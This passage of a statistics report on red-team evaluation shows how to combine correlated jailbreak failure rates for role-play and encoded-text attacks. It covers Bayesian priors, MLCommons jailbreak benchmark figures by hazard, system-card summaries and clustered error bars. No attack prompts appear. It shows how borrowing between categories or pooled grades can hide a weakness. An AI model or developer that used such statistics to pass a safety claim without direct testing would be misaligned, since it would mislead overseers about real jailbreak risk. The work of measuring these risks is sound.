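The weight given to old results is hard to choose from data when there is only one earlier model. If there are several, the variation between them limits how much weight the old results can have. If true role-play rates differ between models with a standard deviation of 6.5 points, the earlier results justify a prior sample size of at most about 20, even if testers made a million attempts on each earlier model. Simply adding up the old attempts would give a prior that no realistic new test could change.

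Experts can help set the weights. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* describes a study in which an expert ranked earlier trials by their relevance to the new one. A red-team evaluator could rank earlier models by how closely their training, safeguards and test conditions match the new model's, and give lower-ranked models less weight. The evaluator still has to choose the weights before the new results are in, or they may be tempted to keep the old data that agree with the new results.

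Old data and expert opinion also overlap. An expert who says 10% because the previous model failed on 40 of 400 role-play attempts has already used those results, and adding the counts to the expert's prior would use them twice. Recording the evidence behind each judgement, as SHELF does, makes this double counting easier to catch. If the expert's opinion rests mainly on the old test, the evaluator can use the discounted counts alone and ask the expert only about what has changed since.

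## Updating the prior with red-team counts and checking the result

The evaluator now combines the test results with a prior whose cells are about 0.75, 1.25, 0.25 and 17.75. The calculation differs for paired and unpaired counts, and results in one category can change the estimate for the other only when the counts are unpaired.

### Paired counts

Suppose testers try 50 requests both ways. The evaluator adds each observed cell to the matching prior cell, as Kavelaars and colleagues do for patients with two yes/no outcomes:

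| | Prior | Test | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 0.75 | 3 | 3.75 |
| Only role-play fails | 1.25 | 5 | 6.25 |
| Only encoded text fails | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Neither fails | 17.75 | 41 | 58.75 |

The posterior is another Olkin-Trikalinos distribution. Adding its cell parameters gives the marginal distributions of the two failure rates, which are Beta(10, 60) for role-play, with a mean of 14.3%, and Beta(5, 65) for encoded text, with a mean of 7.1%.

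Two separate beta priors would have given exactly the same two distributions. When every request has a result in both categories, ρ has no effect on either estimate, because a request's role-play result adds no information about the encoded-text failure rate once its encoded-text result is known.

Pairing does help with comparisons. The difference θ1 − θ2 equals U10 − U01, so only the requests on which exactly one attack succeeds determine which rate is higher. Here the probability that role-play has the higher rate is 98%. Treating the two posteriors as independent would give only about 92%. For quantities without a simple formula, Kavelaars and colleagues repeatedly draw the four cell probabilities from the posterior Dirichlet and add the relevant ones to get each rate.

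### Unpaired counts

With separate requests, the evaluator has k1 failures in n1 role-play attempts and k2 failures in n2 encoded-text attempts. The probability of these counts is proportional to

θ1^k1 (1 − θ1)^(n1 − k1) θ2^k2 (1 − θ2)^(n2 − k2)

Multiplying the prior by this expression does not give another Olkin-Trikalinos distribution. A role-play failure belongs to either the "both fail" cell or the "only role-play fails" cell, and nobody knows which because the testers didn't also try that request as encoded text. The factor θ1^k1 is (U11 + U10)^k1, which expands into a sum with one term for each way of dividing the k1 failures between the two cells. The other three factors expand in the same way.

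Wang and Szabo use this expansion to show that the posterior is a mixture, meaning a weighted average, of Olkin-Trikalinos distributions. Each one corresponds to a different guess about the missing results. The guess consists of four numbers:

- x1, the role-play failures that encoded text would also have broken
- x2, the role-play passes that encoded text would have broken
- y1, the encoded-text failures that role-play would also have broken
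- y2, the encoded-text passes that role-play would have broken

Given a guess, the update is the same as for paired counts. The "both fail" cell becomes α11 + x1 + y1, the "only role-play fails" cell becomes α10 + k1 − x1 + y2, and so on. The weight of each guess is proportional to

C(k1, x1) × C(n1 − k1, x2) × C(k2, y1) × C(n2 − k2, y2) × B(updated cells)

where C counts the ways of choosing the requests and B is the Dirichlet's normalizing constant. With 20 failures in 100 role-play attempts and none in ten encoded-text attempts, there are 21 × 81 × 1 × 11 = 18,711 guesses.

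The posterior for one rate is simpler. For encoded text, it is

Σ g(x) × Beta(α11 + α01 + k2 + n1 − x, α10 + α00 + n2 − k2 + x), for x = 0 to n1

where x is the number of role-play attempts whose requests encoded text would not have broken, and g(x) is the total weight of the guesses with that x. (Wang and Szabo's text describes x the other way round, but their formula requires this meaning.)

Suppose role-play causes failures on 20 of 100 requests and nobody has tested encoded text. On average, encoded text would have caused failures on 7.5 of the 20 requests that failed and 1.1 of the 80 that passed, or 8.6 in total. Adding the prior's one imaginary failure and 20 imaginary attempts gives an estimated failure rate of 9.6/120, or 8.0%. Each beta distribution in the mixture has a standard deviation of roughly 2.5 percentage points, as if testers had made 100 encoded-text attempts. But the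 evaluator does not know how many of those attempts would have failed, and averaging over the possible numbers raises the standard deviation to 5.8 points.

### How the unpaired update performs in a trial design

For the two-group drug trial described earlier, Wang and Szabo set both prior means to 20%. With s = 3 and ρ = 0.5, the cells are 0.36, 0.24, 0.24 and 2.16. The trial stops a group at a 98% posterior probability that its toxicity rate exceeds 20%. The other group then continues, and the stopped group's results still count towards the continuing group's estimate.

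The table gives some of the numbers of toxic events that stop group 1, beyond the ten-patient cases described earlier.

| Patients in each group | Toxic events in group 2 | Separate | Joint, ρ = 0.5 | "Pooled", ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 8 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 8 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The last column approximates true pooling. Wang and Szabo's pooling formula depends only on the total number of toxic events, and with ten patients in each group, both groups stop when that total reaches nine. Their tabulated thresholds for ρ = 0.99 correspond to totals between eight and 14.

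They also calculated how often each rule wrongly stops group 1 when its true rate is exactly 20%, the highest acceptable value. With at most 20 patients per group and a true rate of 10% in group 2, pooling made this error least often, joint monitoring more often, and separate monitoring most often, but no more than 10% of the time. As the true rate in group 2 rose, the error became much more common under pooling and somewhat more common under joint monitoring. It stayed the same under separate monitoring.

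For a fairer comparison, they adjusted the cut-offs so that each rule made this error 10% of the time. Separate monitoring then did best when group 2's true rate was 10% or 20%, and no rule was clearly best at 30% or 40%. Joint monitoring was rarely the best but usually close to it. In one case, with true rates of 40% and 20%, it stopped the more dangerous group more often than separate monitoring did.

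A red-team evaluator faces the same trade-off, because borrowing makes the errors in one category depend on the true rate in the other. A high role-play rate can cause a false alarm about encoded text, and a low one can delay discovering a real weakness there.

### A simple way to compute the posterior

The mixture is exact but awkward to program, and it needs whole-number counts. Effective counts adjusted for clustering, such as 5.4 failures in 27 attempts, don't fit it. The following sampler works with fractional counts too:

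1. Draw θ1 from Beta(α11 + α10 + k1, α01 + α00 + n1 − k1), which is the ordinary update for role-play.
2. Draw R from Beta(α11, α10) and Q from Beta(α01, α00), and set θ2 = θ1 × R + (1 − θ1) × Q.
3. Give the pair the weight θ2^k2 × (1 − θ2)^(n2 − k2), the probability of the encoded-text results up to a constant.
4. Repeat many times and take weighted averages.

R is the failure rate for encoded text on the requests that role-play breaks, and Q is the rate on the rest. Their prior means are 38% and 1.4%. Both are independent of θ1, so role-play results alone do not change them, and the sampler can draw them from the prior. The weights then account for the encoded-text results.

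The computation takes little time. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) draws 10,000 values from each of 100 beta posteriors in under a second on an ordinary processor. Unequal weights reduce precision, but with 20 failures in 100 for role-play and none in ten for encoded text, 10,000 weighted draws are still about as precise as 7,900 equally weighted ones. If encoded text has much more data than role-play, the evaluator should begin with encoded text, because otherwise a few draws will carry nearly all the weight.

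For these data, the posterior mean is 18.0% for role-play and 5.2% for encoded text. Separate priors would give 18.3% and 3.3%. Under the bivariate prior, each set of results informs both estimates, but the ten encoded-text attempts hardly affect the role-play estimate, which is already based on 100 role-play attempts.

### Can role-play results support a claim about encoded text?

The most extreme case is a test of role-play alone, with no encoded-text attempts. Finding 20 failures in 100 role-play attempts raises the estimated encoded-text failure rate to 8.0% and the chance that this rate exceeds 10% from 13.5% to 34%. Finding no failures lowers the estimate to 2.0% and the chance to 2.4%.

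Suppose a developer needs to show with 95% probability that the encoded-text failure rate is below 10%. The prior alone gives a probability of 86.5%. After the clean role-play test, the joint prior gives 97.6%, so the developer could make the claim without testing encoded text.

This result depends heavily on ρ. The table shows the chance that θ2 exceeds 10% after 100 clean role-play attempts.

| Prior | Chance that θ2 is above 10% | Claim met? |
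|---|---|---|
| Separate priors | 13.5% | No |
| ρ = 0.2 | 8.5% | No |
| ρ = 0.5 | 2.4% | Yes |
| ρ = 0.65 | 0.4% | Yes |

The role-play results cannot help the evaluator choose among these rows, however many attempts the testers make. All four priors have the same distribution for θ1, so they predict the role-play results equally well, and evidence for ρ must come from somewhere else.

After the first 100 clean role-play attempts, more role-play testing also adds little reassurance about θ2. If role-play never failed in a million attempts, θ1 would be practically zero and θ2 would equal Q, the failure rate of encoded text on requests that role-play cannot break. Under the prior with ρ = 0.5, Q still has a mean of 1.4% and a 2.1% chance of exceeding 10%.

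Testing θ2 directly is usually easier than defending a value for ρ. With the separate prior for encoded text, ten clean attempts lower the probability that θ2 exceeds 10% to 4.7%, which is enough to support the claim. An evaluator who distrusts that prior and starts from a uniform one needs 28 clean attempts.

Borrowing is easier to justify when a direct test is expensive, for example if each attempt needs a specialist to judge the response. Even then, a cautious evaluator would want results from several earlier models that support the value of ρ, at least a few direct attempts, and a statement of how the conclusion changes without borrowing. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which recommends Bayesian methods for evaluating language models, uses a uniform prior as a conservative starting point. It suggests that informative priors could reduce the number of samples needed but warns that they could also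 hide bias.

A simple policy is to report the higher of two estimates of the encoded-text failure rate, one that borrows from the role-play results and one that does not. Many role-play failures can then raise the estimate and justify testing encoded text sooner, but clean role-play results cannot lower the estimate used in a safety claim. This policy is a way to make decisions when ρ is uncertain, and it does not follow from Bayes' rule. It will sometimes make a safe model look worse than it is, but further encoded-text tests can correct that.

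### Checking the prior before and after the test

Before any testing, the evaluator can run a prior predictive check, which means simulating results from the prior and judging whether they look plausible. For 100 role-play attempts, Beta(2, 18) gives a 2.4% chance of no failures, a 93% chance of between one and 24, and an 11% chance of 20 or more. If 24 failures would astonish the experts, their prior is too wide, and they should revise it before they see any data.

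The evaluator should also simulate the two counts together, because checks on each category alone do not test ρ. After 100 role-play attempts with no failures, the prior with ρ = 0.5 gives an 84% chance that ten encoded-text attempts will all pass and a 3% chance of two or more failures. Experts may accept both marginal distributions and still find this prediction too confident.

After the test, the same calculation shows whether the results conflict with the prior. *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference* (2017) describes such a check for a Dirichlet prior, which suits paired counts directly. The check adds up the prior predictive probabilities of all results that are no more likely than the observed one, and a small total indicates a conflict. For the role-play count, the total is 11% for 20 failures in 100 and 17% for no failures, so neither result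 clearly conflicts with the prior.

Suppose instead that none of 100 role-play attempts causes a failure and two of ten encoded-text attempts do. Taken alone, the encoded-text result is not very surprising, since Beta(1, 19) gives an 11% chance of two or more failures. But given no role-play failures, that chance is only 3%. The marginal priors pass their checks, but the assumed link between the two failure rates looks doubtful.

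The R package *bayprior* offers a quicker approximate check. It divides the gap between the observed rate and the prior mean by their combined uncertainty:

z = (observed rate − prior mean)/√(prior variance + squared standard error)

For 20 failures in 100 role-play attempts, z is 1.3, which is not unusual. The package reports five measures of conflict, but according to its documentation they all reflect the same standardized distance, so they are not independent evidence. For two outcomes, the package combines the distances into one measure that allows for their correlation. The documentation recommends converting proportions to log-odds first, though simulating the counts is even safer at low failure rates.

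The posterior alone does not show a conflict between the prior and the data. If role-play failed 50 times in 100, the evaluator's prior of Beta(2, 18) would become Beta(52, 68), with a mean of 43% and a standard deviation of 4.5 points. A prior of the same size with a mean of 50%, matching the observed rate, would give about the same standard deviation. *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* (2025) discusses this insensitivity and describes using a range of priors, which lead to more widely spread conclusions when the data conflict with them.

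An evaluator can respond to a conflict by weakening the prior, as the 2017 paper on Dirichlet priors does by reducing the prior sample size. The evaluator should then report the original analysis as well, since changing a prior after seeing the data can become a way of choosing the answer. *Confidence, Statistical Evidence and Relative Belief* (2026) notes that even methods designed to be robust to the prior lose that robustness when there is a conflict, so an analysis with a single revised prior is not enough.

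### Results with and without borrowing

According to *bayprior*'s documentation, the United States Food and Drug Administration's 2026 draft guidance on Bayesian trials requests that drug companies show their conclusions hold under other reasonable priors. The equivalent check for two failure rates is to repeat the analysis with different values of ρ and s, and with a separate prior for each rate.

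The choice of ρ usually matters more than the choice of s. After 20 failures in 100 role-play attempts and no encoded-text test, changing s from 5 to 80 with ρ fixed at 0.5 lowers the encoded-text estimate only from 8.5% to 7.0%. Changing ρ from 0 to 0.65 raises it from 5.0% to 8.9%. Moschen and Carvalho's limits on ρ apply to this sweep too, so an evaluator who thinks the link could be stronger than those limits allow would also need to try another family of priors.

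For the analysis without borrowing, the evaluator should use two separate beta priors rather than the Olkin-Trikalinos prior with ρ = 0. The two rates are not fully independent under that prior even when ρ = 0, so role-play results can still change the spread of the encoded-text rate, although they leave its mean unchanged.

| Role-play failures | Encoded-text failures | Encoded-text estimate, separate priors | Encoded-text estimate, ρ = 0.5 |
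|---|---|---|---|
| 20 in 100 | Not tested | 5.0% | 8.0% |
| 20 in 100 | 0 in 10 | 3.3% | 5.2% |
| 0 in 100 | Not tested | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| 0 in 100 | 0 in 10 | 3.3% | 1.4% |
| 0 in 100 | 2 in 10 | 10.0% | 7.3% |

The last row is the most worrying for safety. Encoded text caused a safety failure in a fifth of attempts, but borrowing lowers its estimated failure rate because a different attack did not work.

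A mixture prior reduces this problem. Suppose the evaluator gives equal weight to the joint prior with ρ = 0.5 and to the two separate priors. After the clean role-play test alone, the weights stay equal, and the chance that θ2 exceeds 10% is about 8%, so the developer's claim fails. Suppose the encoded-text test then produces exactly two failures in ten attempts. This result had a probability of 2.4% under the joint prior and 7.8% under the separate priors, so the weight on the joint prior falls from 50% to 24%. The combined estimate is 9.4%, close to the 10% that the separate priors give.

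With many categories, the data can help decide how much to borrow between them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work, analyzed results from five tasks with and without partial pooling across tasks. The researchers chose a partially pooled model by cross-validation, which tests how well a model predicts results left out of the fit. Two failure rates from one AI model are too few for this method, so the evaluator has to show the analyses both with and without borrowing.

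### When the combined estimate falls outside both sources

An evaluator may also want to estimate the difference between the two rates. The estimate can be surprising, as Xie and colleagues found in the migraine trial mentioned earlier. The trial tested whether adding a preventive drug made patients' acute migraine drug work better. In the control group, 31 of 68 patients (45.6%) had pain relief within two hours, compared with 33 of 59 (55.9%) in the treatment group, a difference of 10.3 percentage points.

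Before the trial, 11 experts had each distributed 100 imaginary patients across 12 ranges for this difference, from more than 20 points worse to more than 20 points better. Xie and colleagues averaged the answers and used earlier trials to estimate the success rate in the control group. They then fitted four joint priors: independent betas, the Olkin-Liu prior, and a version of each with uncertain parameters. With the real experts' answers, the expected improvement under the prior was about five points. The median posterior estimates ranged from 7.0 to 9.1 points, which was, as expected, between the experts' estimate and the trial result.

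They then replaced the experts' answers with simulated ones from a skewed Olkin-Liu prior. Its mean success rates were 75% for the control group and about 91% for the treatment group, a difference of 15.9 points. The difference in the trial data was still 10.3 points. The combined estimate was 20.1 points, higher than both, although one would expect it to lie between them. Xie and colleagues called this the discrepant posterior phenomenon.

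Correlation is not necessary for it, because the same thing happened with independent beta priors. That case is easy to check by hand:

| | Control | Treatment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior mean | 75.0% | 90.9% | 15.9 points |
| Prior sample size | 19.5 | 51.5 | |
| Trial result | 45.6% | 55.9% | 10.3 points |
| Number of patients | 68 | 59 | |
| Posterior mean | 52.2% | 72.2% | 20.1 points |

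(Xie and colleagues' simulation gave 21.2 points for this version.) Both rates move down towards the data. The control rate moves most of the way because its prior is equivalent to only 19.5 patients, while the treatment rate moves about half of the way because its prior is equivalent to 51.5. The gap between them therefore widens. It ends up outside the range between the prior gap and the trial gap, even though each posterior mean lies between its own prior mean and trial result.

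Xie and colleagues attribute the phenomenon mainly to skewed priors, although they note that it sometimes occurs without skewness. *Geometric Conditions for the Discrepant Posterior Phenomenon and Connections to Simpson's Paradox* (Chen, Gong and Xie, 2020) shows that neither skewness nor correlation is needed. In one of its examples, the prior and the data are both normal, with no correlation. The gap between two treatments is 0.20 in the prior and 0.05 in the data, but 0.47 in the posterior. This happens because the prior has 70% of the weight in the first treatment's estimate and only 25% in the second's. If the prior had the same weight in both, the posterior gap would lie between 0.05 and 0.20.

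Xie and colleagues report two reactions to their result. Some people accept it as a mathematical fact, on the grounds that anyone who believes the prior should also believe the posterior, however odd it looks. Others want a method that behaves more sensibly in the problem at hand, even if it is less rigorous.

Xie and colleagues propose using confidence distributions instead. A confidence distribution summarizes the evidence about a quantity as a distribution that gives confidence intervals at any level. They use the experts' answers to make one for the difference between the two success rates and the trial data to make another, then combine them, giving more weight to the more precise one. In the skewed example, this gives an estimate of 11.8 points, which lies between the estimates from the two sources. The method is also much easier to compute and doesn't require specifying how the two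 success rates are related.

Robert (2012), in *Comments on "Confidence distribution, the frequentist distribution estimator of a parameter"*, objects that this throws away information. He argues that a confidence distribution either matches a Bayesian posterior, in which case its prior should be stated openly, or breaks the rules of probability. He also suspects that the discrepancy comes from how its discoverers summarized the data for the difference, and he found no discrepancy in his own example. But the discrepancy also appears in the arithmetic above, which uses only ordinary averages. In Robert's example, the priors were equivalent to five and seven observations, while each group had 100, so both estimates followed the data closely.

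Robert is right that information is lost. The simulated prior's expected success rates were 75% and 91%, while the trial's observed rates were 46% and 56%. By *bayprior*'s formula, these gaps have z values of 2.6 and 4.6, both strong signs of conflict. For the difference between the groups, z is only 0.4. Using only that difference gives a reasonable answer but hides how badly wrong the prior was about both groups.

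Red-team data can easily produce the same effect, because testers often make far more attempts in one category than in the other. In the running example, the prior mean failure rate is five points higher for role-play than for encoded text. Suppose testers record 20 failures in 100 role-play attempts and 2 in 10 encoded-text attempts, so both observed rates are 20%. With separate priors, the posterior means are 18.3% and 10.0%, a gap of 8.3 points, which is larger than in either the prior or the data. The joint prior with ρ = 0.5 gives 18.8% and 12.3%, which reduces the gap to 6.6 points, still larger than in either the prior or the data.

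Positive correlation can also make the problem worse. Chen and colleagues tried normal priors with the same means and variances as in the migraine example. The estimated improvement was 31.4 points with no correlation and 38.1 with a correlation of 0.8. It fell to about ten points when they used much wider priors, and also when they let the data determine the prior variances.

A more balanced test is a better remedy in red-teaming. If testers had made 100 attempts in each category and seen 20 failures in both, separate priors would give estimates of 18.3% and 17.5%, a gap of 0.8 points, compared with five points in the prior and zero in the data. If more testing is not possible, the evaluator should report both rates and their numbers of attempts next to any estimate of the difference, so that readers can see which rate still depends mostly on the prior.

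## How evaluators combine correlated pass/fail results now

Evaluators usually combine results from several categories without a joint prior. They list a separate rate for each category, pool the attempts into one rate, average the category rates or convert the result into a grade. Pooling and averaging can give very different results. With 20 failures in 100 role-play attempts and none in ten encoded-text attempts, the pooled failure rate is 18.2%, while the equal-weight average of the two rates is 10%. The pooled rate depends on how testers divided their attempts between the categories, and the average gives the ten encoded-text attempts as much influence as the 100 role-play attempts.

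### The MLCommons benchmark

The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0 uses several of these methods at once. Maple and colleagues tested eight models with downloadable weights, three with up to 31 billion parameters and five larger. They sent each model 264 harmful requests in plain wording, 24 for each of 11 hazards, then the same requests rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The results cover 11 techniques because a limitation in the automated judge ruled out a twelfth.

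In a screening round, the researchers kept only requests that at least two of 12 models had answered unsafely, and preferred the ones that most models had handled safely, so the requests are not a random sample of harmful requests.

| Hazard | Unsafe in plain wording | Unsafe under attack | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
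| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Sex-related crimes | 7.29% | 16.87% | 9.58 |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.85% | 20.45% | 11.59 |
| Defamation | 11.46% | 19.74% | 8.29 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06% | 16.05% | 1.99 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | 2.89 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
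| Overall | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

Each plain-wording rate matches a whole number of unsafe responses out of 192 (24 requests times eight models). The lowest rate, 1.56%, is three responses, and the highest, 20.31%, is 39. The rates under attack are closer together, ranging from 14.78% to 22.66%. Maple and colleagues say the increases are large for violent crimes and weapons because models refused those requests most often in plain wording, so the attacks had more refusals to overcome. Chance may also contribute, since a plain-wording rate that is low by chance makes the increase look larger.

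Across the 11 hazards, the two columns of rates have a correlation of about 0.5. This figure describes how hazards differ when the results of eight models are pooled. Using it as ρ would be a mistake, because ρ describes how the rates vary from one model to another.

Every hazard has the same number of requests, so pooling and equal-weight averaging give the same overall rates here. Still, the overall increase of 7.57 points describes most of the models poorly. Unsafe rates rose by about 21 points on average for the three smaller models, so the average change for the five larger ones was close to zero. Three of those five produced fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it.

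The benchmark also grades each model on its pooled rate. Excellent requires a rate of at most 0.1%. The other grades depend on the model's rate divided by that of a fixed reference model: up to 0.5 is Very Good, above 0.5 but below 1.5 is Good, from 1.5 to below 3 is Fair, and 3 or more is Poor. The grades are given without margins of error. When the 264 requests are plainly worded, a model can earn Excellent only by producing no unsafe responses, but a model with a true unsafe rate of 1%, ten times the limit, would produce none about 7% of the time.

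A pooled grade can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose a model answers 12 of the 24 requests about weapons unsafely and all the others safely. Its pooled rate is 4.5%, so its grade is Very Good if the reference model's rate is 10%.

A worst-category rule, which judges a model by its highest category rate, would catch this model. But the highest of many noisy rates usually overestimates the true rate. If the true rate were 10% for all 11 hazards and testers made 24 independent attempts on each, the highest observed rate would average about 20%. Correlation between the true rates also affects how often such rules fail a model. In the running example, suppose a model fails if θ1 is above 20% or θ2 is above 10%. The prior chance of failing is about 21% if the rates are independent and about 18% if ρ = 0.5, because positive correlation makes the two problems more likely to occur in the same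 models.

Maple and colleagues do not publish each model's results by hazard or by attack category because they decided that results this sensitive should come with margins of error, which the benchmark cannot yet provide. The samples are small, and in the human-labelled set the judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses, which is higher than any rate in the table. Their caution is reasonable, but without these results outsiders cannot use the benchmark to estimate how failure rates in two categories vary together across models.

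The pooled results by attack category offer a rough check on the evaluator's prior means. Role-play and template attacks had the highest average unsafe rate, 35.7%, while encoding attacks were among the categories with rates between 12.0% and 14.9%. The evaluator expected this order, but both rates are well above the prior means of 10% and 5% in the running example.

### Summaries in system cards

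Developers publish system cards, which describe a model's safety tests and their results. Their summaries combine results less formally. On a page about the development of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gives a single refusal rate of 91.5% for a whole set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% could be spread evenly over all the attacks or concentrated in one. If half the requests were role-play and half encoded text, for example, the failure rates could be 8.5% each, or 17% and zero. The uncertainty in the overall rate also depends on the number of requests. With 200 independent requests, a refusal rate of 91.5% would have a 95% interval of about 87% to 95%.

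Other summaries describe results in words. OpenAI's safety overview describes Astra as responding more safely than Sol to difficult requests from real use and from human red-teamers. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as comparable to Opus 4.8 on tests covering the usage policy, user wellbeing, child safety, and bias and integrity. It also reports a high share of harmless responses to single-turn harmful requests.

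In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic in effect counts wins across tests, stating that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all the cyber evaluations and naming four of them. A run of wins is weaker evidence when the tests are correlated, because one underlying improvement may explain most of the wins.

Developers do discuss uncertainty in words. In a September 2026 revision to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded on the limits of its alignment evaluations and cautioned that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. To combine two categories, a reader also needs to know the number of attempts and failures in each, and whether the categories used the same requests.

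### What ignoring the correlation does

When an evaluator averages two rates or subtracts one from the other, the uncertainty of the result depends on their correlation. If v1 and v2 are the variances of the two rates, then

variance of the average = [v1 + v2 + 2ρ√(v1 × v2)]/4

variance of the difference = v1 + v2 − 2ρ√(v1 × v2)

In the running prior, the standard deviations are 6.5 points for role-play and 4.8 for encoded text. The correlation changes the results as follows:

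| | Mean | Standard deviation if independent | Standard deviation with ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two rates | 7.5% | 4.0 points | 4.9 points |
| Role-play minus encoded text | 5 points | 8.1 points | 5.9 points |

If two failure rates are positively correlated, an evaluator who treats them as independent will be too sure of their average and not sure enough of their difference. The estimates tend to be too high or too low together, so their errors cancel less when averaged and more when subtracted.

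The effect of correlation on an average grows with the number of categories. If 11 category rates had equal variances and pairwise correlations of 0.5, the standard deviation of their average would be 2.4 times as large as under independence. Adding categories would therefore reduce uncertainty about the overall rate much less than an evaluator who assumed independence might expect.

The prior correlation matters less as test results accumulate. After 100 attempts in each category on separate requests, the posterior correlation between the two rates falls to about 0.1, because each estimate then depends mainly on its own category's results. But if both categories use the same requests, their sampling errors are also correlated, and more testing doesn't remove that correlation.

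### Error bars for shared requests

Arawjo cites a review of more than 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics. An influential proposal for improving this came from Miller (2024), who recommended clustered standard errors for related questions, such as several questions about one passage of text. As Bowyer and colleagues set it out, the method adds a term to the ordinary variance of an average:

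clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/N²) × Σ (yi − ȳ)(yj − ȳ)

Here N is the number of results, each y is 1 or 0, and ȳ is their average. The sum covers every ordered pair of distinct results from the same cluster. If results in a cluster tend to agree, the sum is positive and the error bar widens.

When both failure rates come from the same requests, the evaluator can subtract one result from the other on each request and calculate the standard error of the mean difference. In the earlier paired test of 50 requests, the failure rates were 16% for role-play and 8% for encoded text. The standard error of their difference is 6.4 points if the two sets of results are treated as separate samples, but 4.8 if the calculation accounts for pairing. For the average of the two rates, accounting for pairing raises the standard error from 3.2 to 3.9 points.

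These corrections deal with clustering and outcome correlation, but they do not borrow information between categories.

### The case against normal approximations

Bowyer and colleagues argue that even clustered standard errors fail in small evaluations, because they rely on the average being roughly normally distributed. They simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which are made by resampling the data, also performed badly. Bayesian intervals based on a uniform prior did well, as did the Wilson interval, a standard non-Bayesian formula for proportions. With clustered questions, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters was reliable at every sample size.

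The lowest rate in the MLCommons table is three unsafe responses out of 192. Its normal 95% interval is −0.2% to 3.3%, which includes impossible negative rates. The Wilson interval is 0.5% to 4.5%. Both are probably too narrow, because the 192 responses came from eight models answering the same 24 requests.

Bowyer and colleagues gave the Bayesian methods an advantage in their simulations by drawing the true rates from the same distributions that they used as priors, which guarantees that Bayesian intervals have the right coverage on average. They also tried mismatched priors and report that Bayesian coverage generally remained at least as good as the normal approximation's.

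Arawjo used a wider range of simulated paired pass/fail results, looked at the worst cases as well as the average, and reached a different conclusion. In these simulations, a non-Bayesian interval by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage than Bowyer and colleagues' paired method, controlled false findings better and ran much faster.

Arawjo's evalstats software remains frequentist because priors can be hard for users to specify, some Bayesian intervals were wider than necessary, many Bayesian methods need heavy computation, and much of the intended audience expects confidence intervals and p-values. Arawjo nevertheless calls a Bayesian version an exciting direction, and one of the software's recommended intervals already draws on a Bayesian method. The reasons for staying frequentist matter less when an evaluator has real knowledge of a category with few tests, because the frequentist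 analysis doesn't use that knowledge.

The two approaches also handle multiple comparisons differently. Eleven hazards give 55 pairs. To keep a 95% chance that all 55 intervals contain the true differences, evalstats by default applies the Šidák correction, which makes a normal interval for each difference about 69% wider. Bayesian hierarchical models usually make no such correction. Instead, they pull the estimates toward each other, which makes extreme differences less common.

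### Finding clusters from the wording of prompts

A clustered analysis requires a record of which prompts belong together, which many benchmarks lack. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) infer the clusters from the text. They convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and group prompts with similar embeddings. Their model treats the number of clusters as unknown, gives each cluster's rate a uniform prior and averages the rates with equal weight.

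They tested the method on four sets of attacks from Garak, an open-source tool for probing model security, and two models with 2.8 billion parameters. Standard methods overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. For one set, the ordinary success rates were 31% on the first model and 21% on the second. Clusters based on embeddings narrowed the gap to 26% and 24%, while clusters labelled by people reversed the order, with rates of 20% and 23%.

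These changes arise partly because equal weighting estimates a different quantity, the average rate per cluster. A group of 50 near-identical prompts therefore counts no more than a single unusual one. This makes sense if the duplicates are an accident of how someone built the test, but not if they reflect how often people use that attack. Each cluster also has an independent prior, so the method corrects the amount of evidence but doesn't use one cluster's results to estimate another's rate.

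### Partial pooling on the logit scale

Hierarchical models are the main alternative to a bivariate beta prior for sharing information between related results. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents the UK AI Security Institute's framework for these models. Each pass or fail is a binomial outcome whose log-odds (logit) are a sum of effects, which can represent the AI model, the subject area, the individual question and the test conditions. A low score on one reasoning benchmark then lowers the estimate for another.

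A simple version for failure rates in several categories is

log-odds of the failure rate = category average + model effect + category effect

The model effect is the same for every category tested on one model, and the category effect is specific to one model in one category. If these effects are independent, with variances τ² and ω², then two categories share only the model effect. The covariance of their log-odds is τ², and each has a variance of τ² + ω², so across models

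correlation of the log-odds = τ²/(τ² + ω²)

If both variances are 0.5, the correlation is 0.5. Suppose typical failure rates are 10% for role-play and 5% for encoded text. If a model's role-play rate turns out to be 23%, which is one unit higher in log-odds, the median for encoded text rises to 8.0%. If the role-play rate is instead 3.9%, one unit lower, the median falls to 3.1%. The rise is larger than the fall, which the Olkin-Trikalinos prior cannot represent.

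The rates are less correlated than their log-odds. With the same variances and very low failure rates, the correlation between the rates is about 0.38. For the rates to have a correlation of 0.5, the model effect would need to account for about 62% of the variance instead of half.

Partial pooling depends on how much data each category has. If the model effect is already well known, the weight on a category's own results is approximately

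ω²/(ω² + sampling variance of the observed log-odds)

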